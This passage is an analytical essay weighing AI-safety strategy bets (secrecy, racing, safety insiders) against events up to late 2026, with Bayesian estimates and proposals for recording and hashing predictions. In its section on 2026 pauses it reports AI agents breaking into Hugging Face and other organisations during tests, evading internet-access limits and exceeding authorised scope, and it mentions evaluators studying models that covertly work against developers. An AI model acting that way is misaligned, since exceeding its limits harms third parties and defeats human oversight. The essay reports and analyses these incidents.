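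| Hoffman | People will read the grant as an endorsement | A defender of the grant later called this its main drawback |
| A commenter | A race has already begun, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did far more to start it | There was a race, but its main cause is still disputed |
| Another commenter | Safety will get a better hearing from a leading laboratory than from MIRI | Largely right, since leading laboratories now publish safety policies |
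| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI may become extraordinarily important | Right |
| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI's leaders appear to share the foundation's values | Doubtful after the departures of 2020 and the board's crisis of 2023 |

Hoffman's warning about racing was good, but it depended on a scenario he considered the less likely one. Other commenters told him that Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu also had serious labs, so it was wrong to picture a race between two companies. They were right about the field, although the company that later started the AI boom was not among the established groups they listed.

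Open Philanthropy wrote that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely and wouldn't be surprised by further disagreements. But it judged the leaders' values from their stated concerns. Amodei, one of its technical advisers, left OpenAI in late 2020. The journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic* that Amodei distrusted Altman and Brockman, according to one person who spoke with him at the time.

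People now quote Hoffman because he was partly right, which creates a selection problem. Ngo found very few public discussions of the issue before ChatGPT, and named four. If each had made one prediction with a 20% chance of coming true by luck, there would still be a 59% chance that at least one came true. If each had made five such predictions, the chance would be about 99%. Correcting for this means scoring every prediction by everyone who wrote at the time, including the people nobody quotes. By that standard, neither the critics nor the foundation did well enough in 2017 for anyone to defer to them now.

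### How long a secret lasts

Secrecy can delay others only until someone copies or rediscovers the secret. This delay is sometimes measurable, and its length is evidence on whether one careful group can hold back a dangerous idea for years, as some people think, or only for a trivial time, as others think.

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 provides the clearest measurement. In February 2019 OpenAI described the model in a paper but released only a small version, for fear of misuse. It released larger versions in May and August. In *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up*, dated 20 August, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet released a full-size model. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, published one, which they estimated cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI released its own full model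 in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

The secret lasted about six months, and several groups that could have ended it sooner chose not to. This supports both defenders of secrecy who think that laboratories can coordinate informally and critics who say that such coordination lasts only until the least patient group acts.

GPT-2 is also unusual because OpenAI eventually released the model it had withheld, so people could see whether it was dangerous. No wave of machine-written propaganda followed in the next year. That is good evidence that the danger was small, but weaker evidence that the delay was a mistake, since OpenAI had called the staged release an experiment in how to publish responsibly. Such practice can be worthwhile even if the first model turns out to be harmless.

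Copying GPT-2 was easy because OpenAI had published the recipe. Chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a language model to reason step by step before it answers, is closer to a true rediscovery. According to *What just happened?*, the pseudonymous researcher Janus knew of the technique more than a year before it became mainstream, and Ngo understands that she didn't publicise it widely because she feared speeding up AI. Andy Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the paper that made the technique famous appeared 19 months after the paper introducing GPT-3. During that time, the public had been using a model much more capable than anyone had announced.

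Janus's silence can't have caused all of that delay. Users of a text-adventure game built on GPT-3 reportedly found the same trick, and models may have needed to improve before it was very useful. If she had published at once, laboratories might have ignored her. If there was an even chance that they would have listened, her silence added perhaps six months to the delay. It also had a downside that nobody foresaw. Many safety researchers now value step-by-step reasoning because people can read it and catch a model planning something harmful, so an earlier start might have helped them too.

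Suppose a withheld idea has a constant chance of reappearing each month. One person thinks ideas take five years on average to reappear, and another thinks they take one. If an idea reappears after 15 months, the likelihoods are 0.2 × e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.16 under the five-year view and e^(−1.25) ≈ 0.29 under the one-year view, so the Bayes factor is about 1.8 in favour of the one-year view.

But these cases are a biased sample, because a list of rediscoveries leaves out ideas that are still secret. On the one-year view, the chance that a valuable idea would stay hidden for eight years is e^(−8), or about 3 in 10,000. On the five-year view, it is about 20%. A single idea that stayed hidden that long would favour the five-year view by about 600 to 1.

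MIRI has kept research private since 2018, and its staff could check how much of it others have since published. If useful ideas are still missing from the literature, secrecy has delayed them by years, though an idea may be missing simply because it doesn't work. If others published the best ideas within a year or two, MIRI accepted the drawbacks of secrecy for only a short delay. Outsiders can't do this check, but MIRI could publish the count without revealing any idea that is still secret.

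### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022 involved both secrecy and racing, and the evidence about it has improved. According to Perrigo, the company had about 50 people that summer and was impressed by its own chatbot. Amodei chose further safety testing, partly to avoid setting off a race. ChatGPT appeared about three months later. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that he suspected the decision was right, "but it's not totally clear-cut". In a podcast reported by NDTV in February 2026, he estimated that the world had "probably" gained a few months and said Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

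Both interviews give Amodei's own account, so they are not independent evidence. In a Reuters story carried by Daily Sabah as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), four other people familiar with the matter say rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022. Altman told staff to develop a competing product as quickly as possible, and ChatGPT came out two weeks later. OpenAI officials had earlier considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023.

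This is nearly conclusive evidence that rivals hurry when they think someone else is ahead. The sources are anonymous, and people at OpenAI may have liked a story in which Anthropic provoked the launch. But part of the account was reported long before the two companies' current rivalry for investors. *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* (Roose, 2023) reported within three months of the launch that OpenAI's staff had received a sudden order in mid-November to release a chatbot in two weeks, which confused some of them.

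Whether Anthropic delayed or hastened the boom depends on what it would otherwise have done. If it had released Claude in late August 2022, the boom would probably have started three months earlier, so holding back delayed it by about three months. If it had never built a chatbot, OpenAI might have waited until March 2023 to release its own, so building one brought the boom forward by about three and a half months. On these dates, holding Claude back only offset the harm done by building it.

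That estimate is fragile. OpenAI had only considered the March date, and another company might have launched first. Without Anthropic, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and sped up its work. The episode is still better evidence than either side usually offers, because it shows both a real sacrifice and how little a company gains by withholding something its rivals know about.

### Whether a lead bought time

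The case for racing depends on the leader using its lead to improve safety. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and held it back for months of testing, but late that year it rushed out ChatGPT, which ran on an older model. A defender of racing can say that OpenAI was careful with the powerful system and hurried only the weaker one. A critic can answer that releasing the weaker one did the damage, because it started a race that has shortened the time available for testing every model since.

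Later events fit the critics' prediction that competitors would respond to one another, and Anthropic, the more careful company, did so too. Daily Sabah reports that around late 2024 Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, after seeing OpenAI's success with them. After Anthropic's coding tool became popular in late 2025, OpenAI put more resources into its own. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially filed to go public, and OpenAI followed a week later.

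Competition also spread some safety measures. After Anthropic published its scaling policy, OpenAI published a similar one about three months later and DeepMind about eight months later. This supports the insider and racing bets. But a company can write a policy without slowing down, and Anthropic has since dropped its own pledge to pause.

The 2026 pauses test the bets more directly. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which restarted on 28 August. OpenAI began rolling out its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. On 20 September another agent evaded limits on internet access, and OpenAI announced a broader pause on training and tool use for its most capable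 models. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic's own models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

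Defenders say that companies whose leaders take the danger seriously stopped when they saw it, while preparing to sell shares. Critics say that these companies built systems they couldn't contain, stopped after the damage, and restarted within weeks. A company planning a share sale also has selfish reasons to pause, since investors and regulators dislike accidents.

Most of these pauses do little to separate the two readings, because both predict some pause after a public accident. If defenders gave such a pause a 90% chance and critics 75%, the Bayes factor is only 1.2. A pause prompted by a company's own tests, before anything had gone wrong in public, would be much better evidence. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest. Defenders might have given such a decision a 50% chance and critics 15%, for a factor of 3.3, but it followed two months of bad publicity, which makes a selfish explanation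 more likely and lowers the factor.

The pauses don't show that a lead was necessary either. Meta, which had no comparable lead, also delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). What OpenAI does next matters more. It has said it will resume training only when it is confident that it has additional safeguards. If it resumes as soon as a rival pulls ahead and can't name the safeguards, critics will have been right about this pause.

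### Insiders, money and dissent

An insider bet should sometimes make a company do things that cost it money. Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is the best example. NDTV reports that Amodei has mentioned others, saying that Anthropic had angered its chip suppliers by the chip policies it supported and had openly disagreed with the US government about AI regulation.

Such costs are weaker evidence if the company later recoups them. Many people in AI safety saw the decision to withhold Claude as a sign that Anthropic put safety above money, and that reputation helped the company recruit. Limits on chip sales to China also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Jack Clark, who leads its policy work, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was to show "that a safer technology makes more money". If he is right, a purely commercial company would make many of the same choices, and careful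 conduct would be poor evidence that safety-minded insiders had changed anything.

Amodei also set a harder test in 2024. If making AI safe proved nearly impossible, he wanted Anthropic to collect very strong evidence and take it to governments, which he thought would not yet find such a warning credible. In September 2026, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. This is evidence against critics who expected Anthropic's leaders never to ask for a slowdown. But Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

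Insiders should also leave a record of public dissent, but there has been little of it. *What just happened?* names only a few clear examples of people in the field standing up to the powerful, including Kokotajlo and, to some extent, the OpenAI board. Irving, who has since moved to a government institute, wrote that safety work in laboratories also speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for doing it anyway were correct in many cases but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

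Silence from former insiders is hard to interpret because non-disparagement agreements may explain it. Testimony from former insiders who have nothing to gain is better evidence. Ngo wrote that almost all the value of his and Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI came from learning to handle hostile internal politics, which neither had planned and which most alignment researchers there got worse at. He also refused credit for leaving, saying he left mainly because his team was closed. He is now a critic, so his judgement of the company isn't neutral, but his admission about his own departure is against his interest.

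Ngo also describes a prediction that failed. Researchers presented RLHF as a first step towards scalable oversight. If that plan had been the real reason for the work, the next step should have received serious effort, but Ngo knows of only two principled attempts at OpenAI, and neither got far. Anthropic does have a team for this problem, led by Marks, so the plan survived in some form, though Ngo thinks its methods mostly hand the checking over to other AI systems.

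### Five days in November

OpenAI's board gave safety-minded people as much formal power as anyone had gained over an AI company. A nonprofit controlled the business, and its directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors (Sutskever, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) used that power to dismiss Altman. He had recently objected to a paper Toner co-wrote, which contrasted ChatGPT's launch with Anthropic's decision to delay Claude.

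Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. According to Daily Sabah, the board talked briefly with Amodei about merging OpenAI and Anthropic under his leadership, and the news infuriated many of the staff. Within five days Altman had agreed to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and D'Angelo kept his.

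This event comes closer than any other to a doubly decisive test. Suppose such a decision would be reversed 20% of the time if the board had real control, and 80% of the time if it had control only on paper. The reversal then favours, by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 to 1, the view that the board had control only on paper.

Defenders of the insider bet can argue that the directors had real power and used it badly. They had not prepared the staff or Microsoft, and the public never learned exactly what Altman had done. If a board acting this clumsily would have succeeded only half the time even with real control, the factor falls to 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. It is also unclear whether safety was at issue, since OpenAI denied it in its summary of the later investigation. But the result is still relevant to safety disputes, because the staff and Microsoft could have reversed a decision made for safety reasons in the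 same way.

The employees mattered most. A board can dismiss one person, but it can't make hundreds of researchers stay, and OpenAI would have been worth little without them. Formal power over an AI company therefore needs the staff's support to hold in a crisis. Neither Hoffman nor the foundation had predicted this.

Anthropic's founders gave their company a different structure from OpenAI's. Perrigo describes a trust whose members hold no shares and can elect and remove some of the directors, a number due to reach three out of five by late 2024. A separate body may be harder to capture than a board that includes the chief executive. But its members would still have to deal with staff who are free to leave, and they have never publicly used their power against the company's leaders, so the structure has not faced as hard a test as OpenAI's.

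### Companies with and without worried insiders

If insiders make companies safer, companies that employ many of them should behave better than those that employ few. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies in its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta and xAI a D, and the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek an F. The three companies with the longest history of employing alignment researchers got the highest grades.

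The ranking supports the defenders' view, but companies score higher on the index for publishing policies and research, which is what safety researchers produce. A company might therefore earn a better grade without behaving much better. xAI also breaks the pattern, because it didn't get a good grade even though Musk has feared AI for longer than almost any other founder.

The larger difficulty is that insiders choose where to work. Suppose there are ten AI companies, five with cautious founders and five with careless ones. Cautious companies adopt a serious safety plan 80% of the time and careless ones 20%. Safety-minded researchers join four of the cautious companies and one careless one, and change nothing. The companies with insiders will then have a plan 68% of the time and the others 32%, a gap of 36 points that comes entirely from the founders.

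Selection can also hide a benefit of having insiders. If worried people deliberately joined the most dangerous companies, those companies could look worse than others even if the insiders had improved them.

A better comparison is of one company before and after insiders leave. Amodei's group left OpenAI in 2020, and Sutskever and Leike, who led its main long-term safety team, left in May 2024. Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and OpenAI disbanded the team. That fits the claim that insiders had been protecting safety work. Yet OpenAI paused more of its work in 2026 than it ever had while these people were there. Defenders of the insider strategy can reply that the departed staff wrote the rules OpenAI later applied, and that AI had become far more dangerous by then. Both replies are plausible, so the comparison doesn't settle much.

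The three companies with many insiders published safety frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024. Public pressure brought in Meta and xAI at least nine months later, in February 2025, after governments had obtained promises from companies at a summit in Seoul. This timing is moderate evidence that insiders speed up written commitments, but it is no evidence about whether companies keep them.

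### The evidence by bet

The strengths in the last column are judgements, and they allow for anonymous sources, interested witnesses and the small number of cases.

| Bet | What defenders predict | What critics predict | What happened | How strongly it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy: delay | Withheld work stays out of reach for years | Others copy or find it within months | GPT-2 lasted six months and chain-of-thought prompting over a year; MIRI's ideas are still private | Moderately for critics on published methods, not at all on MIRI |
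| Secrecy: danger | The withheld work would have done serious harm | Most of it was harmless | GPT-2's full release brought no wave of misuse | Strongly for critics on GPT-2 alone |
| Racing: rivals | A lead lets a laboratory take its time | Rivals speed up and the leader follows | Rumours of Claude led OpenAI to launch ChatGPT in two weeks | Fairly strongly for critics |
| Racing: safety time | Leaders stop when they see danger | They stop briefly, after accidents | OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026 after breaches, and OpenAI shelved a model over internal tests | Weakly for defenders, pending how OpenAI resumes |
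| Insider: sacrifice | The company gives up money for safety | It does what pays | Anthropic held Claude back and lost the consumer lead | Moderately for defenders, less if the reputation paid it back |
| Insider: formal power | It holds when used | Staff and investors can reverse it | OpenAI's board lost within five days | Moderately for critics |
| Insider: comparison | Companies with insiders behave better | Cautious founders attract insiders | Those companies got better grades and published frameworks first, but Meta also delayed a model | Weakly for defenders |

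## Writing down a bet so that it can be judged later

Sutskever and Altman's published emails contain no probability of a fast takeoff, so nobody can check whether their estimates in 2015 were reasonable. Someone making a bet today can avoid this problem by writing a short record, including their probability estimates, before acting. In Baron and Hershey's terms, the record turns Actor Information, which only the decider has, into Joint Information, which the judge also has. They noted that the decider and the judge may be the same person at different times, so a record also helps people learn from their own decisions.

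A record that can be scored later contains the options the bettor considered, the probabilities, the cruxes (beliefs that would change the decision if they proved false), a result that would count as failure, and a review date. If the options are missing, nobody can tell whether the bettor ignored a better one. The bettor can also always claim that only the timing was off, unless the record defines failure and sets a date. Tetlock often heard this defence from the experts he studied.

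Imagine a researcher deciding at the start of 2027 whether to join an AI company's safety-testing team. Her record might look like this.

| Element | Her entry |
|---|---|
| Options considered | Join the company, stay at her university, or join a government testing institute |
| Probabilities and stakes | 60% that the team has real influence. If it does, her presence raises the chance of a needed delay by 25 points; if not, by nothing. The delay is worth 100 units. Joining costs 10, counting the work she gives up and any help she gives the company in moving faster |
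| Cruxes | The team's chance of real influence is above 40%, and the company wouldn't otherwise hire someone equally careful |
| Result that counts as failure | In two years, managers never let the team test a major model before fixing its launch date |
| Review date | 1 January 2029 |

Her expected gain is 0.6 × 0.25 × 100 = 15 units against a loss of 10, so joining is prudent by her own figures. At the 40% in her cruxes, the gain and loss would be equal.

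She can't observe influence directly, so she chose an event that influence should make more likely. Suppose she gives early testing an 80% chance if the team has influence and 30% if it doesn't. If early testing never happens, the Bayes factor is 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 against influence, and her estimate that the team has influence falls from 60% to 30%. That is below 40%, so she should leave, assuming that staying has as large a downside as joining did. If early testing does happen, her estimate rises to 80%.

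All these figures are rough, but a critic can challenge the 25 points before she starts work, and she will have to explain herself if she stays after a failure. She could still cheat by choosing an event that is almost certain to happen. Asking a sceptical colleague to choose the event would make that harder.

### Evidence that records help

The evidence is most direct for hindsight bias. Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some estimated the probability of each without knowing the answer. Others learned that one diagnosis was correct and estimated the probabilities they would have given without knowing that. Hindsight bias was less common among participants who also had to write one reason why each diagnosis might be right. A record that includes the case for the rejected options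 would prompt a later judge to consider why those options might have been right.

A longer list of alternative outcomes isn't necessarily better. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) gave people Fischhoff's story of the war between the British and the Gurkhas and asked them to list either two or ten thoughts about how it could have ended differently. Those who listed ten showed more hindsight bias than those who listed two, apparently because struggling to find ten made the real ending seem inevitable.

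Other experiments study accountability, which can be for process, where people have to justify how they reached a decision, or for results, where they have to answer for how it turned out. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and found that accountability improves thinking only under narrow conditions. People have to learn, before they form an opinion, that they will need to justify it. The audience should be well informed and care more about accuracy and sound reasoning than about any particular result, and people should not know its views in advance. People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to say it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did.

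In one such experiment, Tetlock and Kim (1987) asked participants to predict how strangers had answered a personality test after seeing some of the strangers' other answers. Participants who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their predictions were less overconfident. Telling participants only after they had seen the answers did not reduce their overconfidence. This suggests that it is better to write the record before deciding. Records written for the AI safety community may help less, because the community is small and its members mostly know one another's views.

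In a later study, *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be held accountable for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. All three accountable groups forecast better than the group with no accountability. People accountable for accuracy forecast better than those accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. But people accountable for process shared knowledge more usefully, which improved the accuracy of others who read their explanations.

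The two findings are compatible, because the tournament's forecasters answered many questions and soon learned whether they were right. An insider makes one or two large bets in a career and may wait ten years to learn how they turned out, so accountability for process probably matters more for insiders.

None of these experiments tested anything like the researcher's record. The participants had no career or fortune at stake, and the questions took minutes or months to resolve. The main argument for writing down strategy bets is therefore that judges need the information, and the experimental support is modest.

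### Stating cruxes in public

In *What just happened?*, Ngo proposes that people state their cruxes and admit when one proves false. They could change a crux if they said so publicly. He wants individuals to make these statements because he thinks nobody ends up answerable for a group's statement. He doesn't want a central body to judge them. Readers would decide whom to work for, fund and associate with based on the statements and how sincere they seem.

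Ngo argues that research is robustly valuable if people of high integrity do it with the aim of deep scientific understanding, and he invites readers to watch whether he sticks to this standard. That would be hard to judge, since he gives no test of integrity and sets no date.

Confidentiality can make it hard for insiders to write down their cruxes, which often concern things their employer keeps secret. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whichever account is right, colleagues who watched the dismissals have a reason to keep their cruxes vague.

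A written crux can also become evidence in court. Musk's lawsuit exposed the private emails of OpenAI's founders, and California sued the company in November 2026, alleging that 80 incidents showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A director who wrote that a product had a 10% chance of causing serious harm would give a plaintiff useful evidence. The estimate could also help the defence by showing that the director had considered the danger, but cautious lawyers will probably advise against writing it down.

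Public cruxes may also help rivals. If a company announces that it will pause only when it has a six-month lead, its competitors learn how close they must stay to prevent a pause.

People can also game the system by choosing cruxes that can't fail. Kulveit, who had argued that restraint earns almost no credit, raised a harder problem in the same discussion. He thinks money and status change what people sincerely believe, until the actions that earn these rewards seem harmless or even helpful. Someone whose beliefs had drifted would honestly report that their crux still held, though a dated record would at least let others see the drift. Kulveit also doubted that most people could keep making sacrifices for integrity. Ngo answered that he was mainly trying to improve a few leaders, whose example would make such sacrifices easier for everyone else.

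### Records that stay sealed

A bettor can avoid several of these objections by writing a record now and publishing it later. Joliot-Curie had refused Szilard's request for secrecy in the spring of 1939, but that October, after war had begun, his team gave the French Academy of Sciences a sealed envelope containing a description of how uranium could sustain a chain reaction. The Academy opened it in 1949, so nobody had to rely on the team's memory of what it had known ten years earlier.

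A cryptographic hash can show that a record hasn't changed, without the keeper trusted by both sides that a sealed document needs. One of Ngo's commenters suggested using this kind of short code for withheld ideas. The author runs the record through a standard method such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into 64 characters, and posts the code on a public page that shows the date. On the release date, the author publishes the text, and anyone can run it through the same method. If the codes match, the text is exactly the same.

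If an author publishes the hash of a record that says only "I think the chance is X%", an outsider can hash all 101 whole-number versions and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to the text before hashing prevents this. An author could also hash ten contradictory forecasts and later reveal only the one that came true, so readers should ask how many records exist and count any that the author doesn't reveal as a failure.

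A hash proves that a text existed, but not that the reasons in it were the author's real reasons. It also gives little protection in a lawsuit, because the author has to keep the text and a court can demand it.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Outside reviewers can check more than a hash allows, because they can compare a company's private records with its public statements. METR did this with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers the danger of AI speeding up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

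*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below double. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above double. Readers of the public version couldn't have known how close the estimate was to double.

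Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust. METR was free to state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the removal. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them as a way to protect commercial secrets and avoid giving others a roadmap for going faster.

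That assessment began before the companies' best-known promise on the subject. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. By mid-November the two companies had made these arrangements, among others.

| Company | Evaluator | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six staff with company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture |
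| Anthropic | SecureBio | Reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, studying whether models work covertly against their developers |
| OpenAI | METR | Looks for misbehaviour in one large training run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, with no public results on internal-only models |
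| OpenAI | Goodfire | Studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR has the strongest position at Anthropic. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings, according to the Reuters story *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, carried by CNA. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic's choice of Accenture as its first named evaluator is more awkward because the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

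OpenAI has not kept Altman's pledge so far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that its evaluators have short contracts, can't access the company's internal chat and are limited in whom they can talk to. OpenAI presented the scheme as supporting its commitments under the voluntary White House accord, and Mowshowitz notes that it didn't mention Altman's promise. However, OpenAI can't remove a finding from Apollo Research's reports merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a right to publicly explain the limits of the work. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it could still widen access.

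Critics could judge Altman's pledge within about two months because "employee-level access" is specific enough to check. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has asked evaluators to judge its larger bets, and Mowshowitz notes that none of OpenAI's four evaluators will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Evaluators with METR's access at Anthropic could judge the bets and check the commitments. They could keep a company's sealed reasons for a major decision and report on a fixed date whether those reasons matched the ones it gave the public.

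### A bet made in September 2026

Christiano made a new insider bet that month by joining the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, where he serves on the Safety and Security Committee. He explained why in a LessWrong post, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), which contains some of the information needed to judge the bet later.

The best part is Christiano's estimate of the risk that people lose control of superintelligent AI, which he puts at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These numbers imply that he expects the danger to grow, because if the first year passes safely, the chance for the following two is (0.15 − 0.04) / 0.96 ≈ 11.5%, or about 6% a year. But he doesn't estimate how much his membership might reduce the risk or what harm it might do, so nobody can apply the test of prudence to his decision.

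He states only some of his cruxes. He argues that AI could soon automate AI research and set off a very fast takeoff, and that today's training might lead AI agents to undermine human control. If either belief proved false, his estimate of the danger should fall, but he doesn't say whether he would then leave the board. His decision depends most on the belief that the board can change what OpenAI does, and on this he writes only that OpenAI could significantly reduce risk if it "rises to the occasion".

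One commenter asked what would now get done because Christiano was involved. Another quoted an agreement with California's attorney general under which the committee can halt a release. A sceptic had already pointed out that most of the danger comes from training and internal use, before any release. Christiano could turn that objection into a test, for instance by saying he would count it as a failure if OpenAI began a major training run without the committee's review.

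The statement doesn't discuss alternatives, such as remaining an independent public voice, or set a review date. Christiano asks people to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" but doesn't name any that would show his decision was a mistake. His forecasts suggest two natural times for a review, September 2027 and September 2029.

His position also limits what he can say. Commenters discussed how far being a director had softened his tone. When asked about his earlier departure from OpenAI, he confirmed that he had signed its standard non-disparagement agreement and had never said so publicly. He also said he holds no OpenAI shares. If he hashed a fuller version of the statement now and published it when he left the board, he could be franker without breaking a director's confidences today.

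Within weeks of his post, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. If Christiano had written that the committee had a 20% chance of stopping a release in his first year, and explained how outsiders could tell if it did, the decision would be some evidence about his bet. Without that, his supporters can attribute the decision to the committee and his critics to the summer's bad publicity.
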